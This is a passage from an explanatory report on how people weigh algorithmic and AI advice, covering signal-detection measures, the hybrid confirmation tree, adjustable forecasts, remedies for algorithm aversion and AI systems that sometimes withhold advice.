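Intentions to follow the algorithm and to follow the expert were also positively correlated (0.37), even though nobody can follow advice to buy a stock and advice to sell it. The ratings may partly measure a general readiness to take advice. People who liked both algorithms and experts had the strongest intention to follow the algorithm (4.80), and Pal and colleagues suggest that the contradiction didn't bother them. They would have had to choose between the two if the experiment had made them buy or sell.

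The experiment measured only whom people said they would follow. Neither recommendation was right or wrong, so the results don't show how well people choose.

### Discrimination and overall use

To choose well, people have to follow advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measure this with signal detection theory, a standard way to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. They start with two rates. The hit rate is how often people adopt an AI's answer when it contradicts their own and is right. The false-alarm rate is how often they adopt it when it contradicts their own and is wrong. The usual formulas then give two scores:

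- discrimination: *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- response bias: *c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *d′* is 0, people adopt right and wrong advice equally often. They tend to reject advice when *c* is positive and accept it when *c* is negative.

Across 10 datasets, people adopted 34% of the right answers that contradicted their own and 20% of the wrong ones. These averages give a *c* of about 0.63 (people were reluctant to take advice) and a *d′* of about 0.43 (they were not very good at telling which advice to take). With that *d′*, someone who compared one right and one wrong recommendation would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

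A remedy for algorithm aversion could raise the hit rate from 34% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 43%. People would use the algorithm much more, but their *d′* would stay the same. Suppose this happens over 100 disagreements:

| How often the AI is right in the disagreements | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 52 | 59 |
| 40 times | 62 | 58 |

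The same remedy improves decisions in the first case but worsens them in the second, and over-reliance more than doubles in both. Being better at telling good advice from bad would help in either case, so it matters whether a remedy improves that ability or changes how much people rely on advice overall.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

One solution is not to show people the AI's advice at all. Berger and colleagues test a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, for decisions with two possible answers:

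1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and this settles it.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows what would happen in 100 cases. The last column assumes that people see the AI's advice and, when it contradicts them, adopt it at the rates above, 34% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong.

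| First person | AI | Cases | Correct with the tree | Correct if the person sees the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16.8 | 8.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 82.6 | 75.4 |

The second person judges the 38 disputed cases and gets 70% of them right. The tree therefore does better than the AI alone, which gets 80 right. A person who sees the AI's advice does worse than the AI.

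Berger and colleagues tested this on real judgments, using 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They paired people who had judged the same case without advice, worked out what the tree would have decided, and compared this with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

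Explaining the AI's advice didn't remove this advantage. In a further comparison of 50,390 decisions by people who saw explanations, the tree did better in 11 of 16 conditions, about equally well in two and worse in three. The explanations also didn't clearly improve discrimination overall. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) notes that people remain imperfect at choosing which contradictory advice to accept, even when the AI's advice comes with an explanation or a confidence level.

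All three defeats came from one task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, so a second person's answer was little better than chance. The AI was right 87% of the time. If errors were independent, the tree would be right about 70% of the time at those accuracies, far below the AI alone. Berger and colleagues calculate that people who saw the advice could have matched or beaten the tree on this task by accepting more of it. Encouraging people to accept more advice is sensible when the AI is much more accurate than they are.

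### Where the tree's advantage comes from

The worked example makes the tree look better than it is, because people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. In the real data, the second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right.

Out of every 100 cases, the AI contradicted the first person in 34, and it was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. On average, people who saw the advice would settle about 17.5 of these disagreements correctly and the tree would settle about 21, but always adopting the AI's answer would also settle 21 correctly.

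The averages also suggest that the tree mostly increases use of the AI's answers. The tree ended up with the AI's answer in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 53% when it was wrong. That gives a *d′* of about 0.48, barely higher than the 0.43 for people who saw the advice. Berger and colleagues say advised people do worse than the tree because they can't tell right advice from wrong and because they take too little of it. The tree seems mainly to correct for taking too little advice.

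When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people who had seen the advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. These are averages, and results may differ between tasks, since in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone, and the tree did better still.

The tree also used a second person, who judged between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task, while people who saw the AI's advice decided alone. Some of the tree's advantage may come from this second human opinion rather than from hiding the AI's advice. A fairer test would also give advised people a colleague to settle their disagreements with the AI.

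*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among humans and needed 28 to 44% fewer human judgments. An organisation that already asks several people to review each case could therefore save work by using the tree.

The tree's advantage over AI advice depends on how good the second person is at the task. Berger and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how well they did without advice. When someone from the top group settled the disagreements, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points for first judges in the bottom group and by 5.6 points for those in the top group. The tree did slightly worse than AI advice when someone from the bottom group settled them. A hospital could let junior staff judge first and have its most experienced people settle the disputed cases.

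The hospital in the records case could use the tree for factual questions, such as whether the caller is really a paramedic. A staff member would check the caller's details before seeing the system's conclusion, and a colleague would check them again if the staff member and the system disagreed. The tree is less useful for deciding whether an emergency justifies breaking confidentiality, because the staff member and the system could agree and still be morally wrong. They might also agree to release a record that the written rule protects, and under the tree nobody would review that decision.

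### Letting people adjust the algorithm

Another approach is to show people the algorithm's forecast and let them change it a little. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in four experiments, mostly by having participants predict how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first three experiments, they had to choose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own before making 20 paid forecasts. Some could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could change them within limits. The table shows the share who chose the model.

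| Experiment | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: maths ranks, 288 people | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2: airline passengers by state, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3: maths ranks, 816 people | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | Not tested |

The amount by which people could adjust the model's forecasts made little difference to how many chose to use it. About as many people chose the model with a limit of 2 percentiles as with a limit of 10, even though 2 percentiles is tiny compared with the model's typical error of 17.5. In the first experiment, people who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 4.7 on average.

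The fourth experiment, with 818 people, gives the clearest picture of what the changes did to accuracy. After a first round, participants chose how to make 10 more forecasts:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.3 |
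| Own forecasts, without seeing the model's | 24.5 |

Small changes to the forecasts had no detectable effect on accuracy, while unlimited changes seem to have reduced it by about 2 percentiles. Participants chose their own method, so more careful people may have picked the better ones. But in the first round, where the researchers assigned the methods at random, people who could change the forecasts freely also did significantly worse than people who could not change them.

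Letting people change a model's forecasts can improve average accuracy even if the changes don't improve the forecasts, because more people then choose to use the model. Suppose people who use the model miss by about 18 percentiles and people who don't miss by 24.5. If the share using it rises from 47% to 71%, the average error falls from about 21.5 to 20. In the second experiment, however, people who could make unlimited changes to 10 forecasts did no better overall than people who could make none, although far more of them chose the model. This was partly because some of them changed its forecasts too much.

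Participants used the model more when they could change its forecasts, but there was no sign that they got better at telling which forecasts were wrong. If they had known, their changes would have made the forecasts more accurate. Letting people make changes worked because the model forecast better than the participants did. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people might not accept a much less accurate model, and if they did, they would be worse off.

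Being able to change a model's forecasts also affected how people reacted to its errors. In the fourth experiment, people who had to use the forecasts unchanged in the first round became less satisfied and less confident after learning how far off they were. People who had been able to change the forecasts did not, even though their results were, if anything, slightly worse. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change it. Letting people make changes helps if they would otherwise abandon a good model after a few mistakes, but it could also make them slow to abandon a bad one.

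A strict limit would also block some of the most useful corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts' large changes to an algorithm's forecasts reduced errors, while their small changes were unnecessary. The allocator in the earlier example, who knows that a shop is about to close, would need to change the forecast by more than 5%.

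### Does the effect of control hold up?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea again with a new task. Its 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, from facts such as the temperature and the time of day. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. Some participants could change its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, some could change them freely, and some couldn't change them at all. Half also saw charts showing how each fact affected the prediction.

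People again chose the model more often when they could change its predictions. Seeing how it worked made no significant difference, in line with the apartment-price experiments.

Bohlen and colleagues also report that 68 participants beat the model, and that 67 of them had access to its predictions. They take this as a sign that people could find and correct the model's errors, but it could also be luck. Someone who makes small random changes to a good forecast will sometimes improve it over 20 rounds, while someone working without the forecast will rarely come close to the model's accuracy. A better test would be whether people made larger changes where the model's errors were larger.

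*Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, a less successful replication, only partly confirmed the effect of letting people decide how to use a model's predictions and raised concerns about reproducibility.

### Making algorithms more appealing

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who received a remedy would show less aversion than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time. Remedies that changed the setting in which people used the algorithm worked better than those aimed at the person or the algorithm. Their average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, which raises the 56% to about 65%.

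Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two remedies: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither would help people recognise a wrong recommendation. That others found an algorithm useful may be a reason to trust it in general, but they may have had no better way of checking it. Describing a task as objective doesn't change the algorithm's accuracy.

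A "learning" label that appears on every recommendation also doesn't help people tell the good ones from the bad. In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five experiments with 1,167 participants and real incentives, people used algorithms more when the algorithms were labelled as learning. This fits the earlier finding that people trust algorithms more when the algorithms seem able to improve. But an algorithm that learns can still be wrong about the case at hand.

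Feedback on accuracy is more selective, and in the chatbot experiments it made people rely less on a bad adviser. Holding pilots accountable, by contrast, didn't significantly reduce their automation errors.

A meta-analysis of algorithm aversion can't show whether these remedies improve decisions, because less aversion isn't always better. If a remedy makes people accept 20% more of an algorithm's advice, researchers also need to know how much of that advice was wrong. To find out, they would have to give participants some bad advice.

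### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

People may also use advice better if they receive less of it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they were right.

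Half of the 455 participants in the analysis received AI advice on all eight decisions. The others read that their AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and for two of the decisions it displayed "No advice available." The researchers actually chose those two at random from the third to the sixth decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer.

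| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice if the AI had sometimes withheld it. Others accepted slightly less, though that drop could be due to chance. This effect differed significantly between the two groups. It depended on how skilled people thought they were, since their actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded.

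The gap among self-rated experts seems to have opened because those who always received advice took it less often over time. When their first answer was wrong, they accepted the AI's advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes gave no advice, the rate rose from 61% to 67%, which could easily be chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that evaluating every recommendation is tiring and that an occasional break helps. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice (2.1 versus 2.6 out of 5), while other participants reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Participants also rated their effort after making all their decisions, so people who had found the advice easy to accept may have remembered the task as less tiring.

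Another possibility is that constant advice annoyed people. In cases where one group received no advice, the other was told to choose a particular good option, even if they had already chosen a different, equally good one. An expert might well lose patience with such an adviser. However, people who had encountered more of these disagreements were no less likely to accept advice later.

Self-rated experts whose AI sometimes gave no advice also seemed more likely to end up with a good answer. All of the advice was good, so accepting more of it could only make them more accurate. The result therefore doesn't show that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. If some of the advice had been bad, the same willingness to accept it could have led to more mistakes.

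A real system could withhold the advice it is least sure of, which would protect people from some errors even if they got no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI would be right in 80 cases out of 100. If it withholds its advice in 20 cases, and would have been wrong in 12 of them, then 72 of its remaining 80 recommendations are right, or 90%. Someone who follows all of its advice makes 8 errors by doing so instead of 20. They also have to decide 20 cases without help, and these may be the hardest ones.

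The 8 remaining errors would be cases the system did not classify as doubtful. An overseer who knows that the system gives no advice when its confidence is low could reasonably put more trust in the advice it does give, and so might check that advice less. In the hospital, an impostor who gave all the right details could cause this kind of error, because nothing in the call would lower the system's confidence that the caller was a paramedic.
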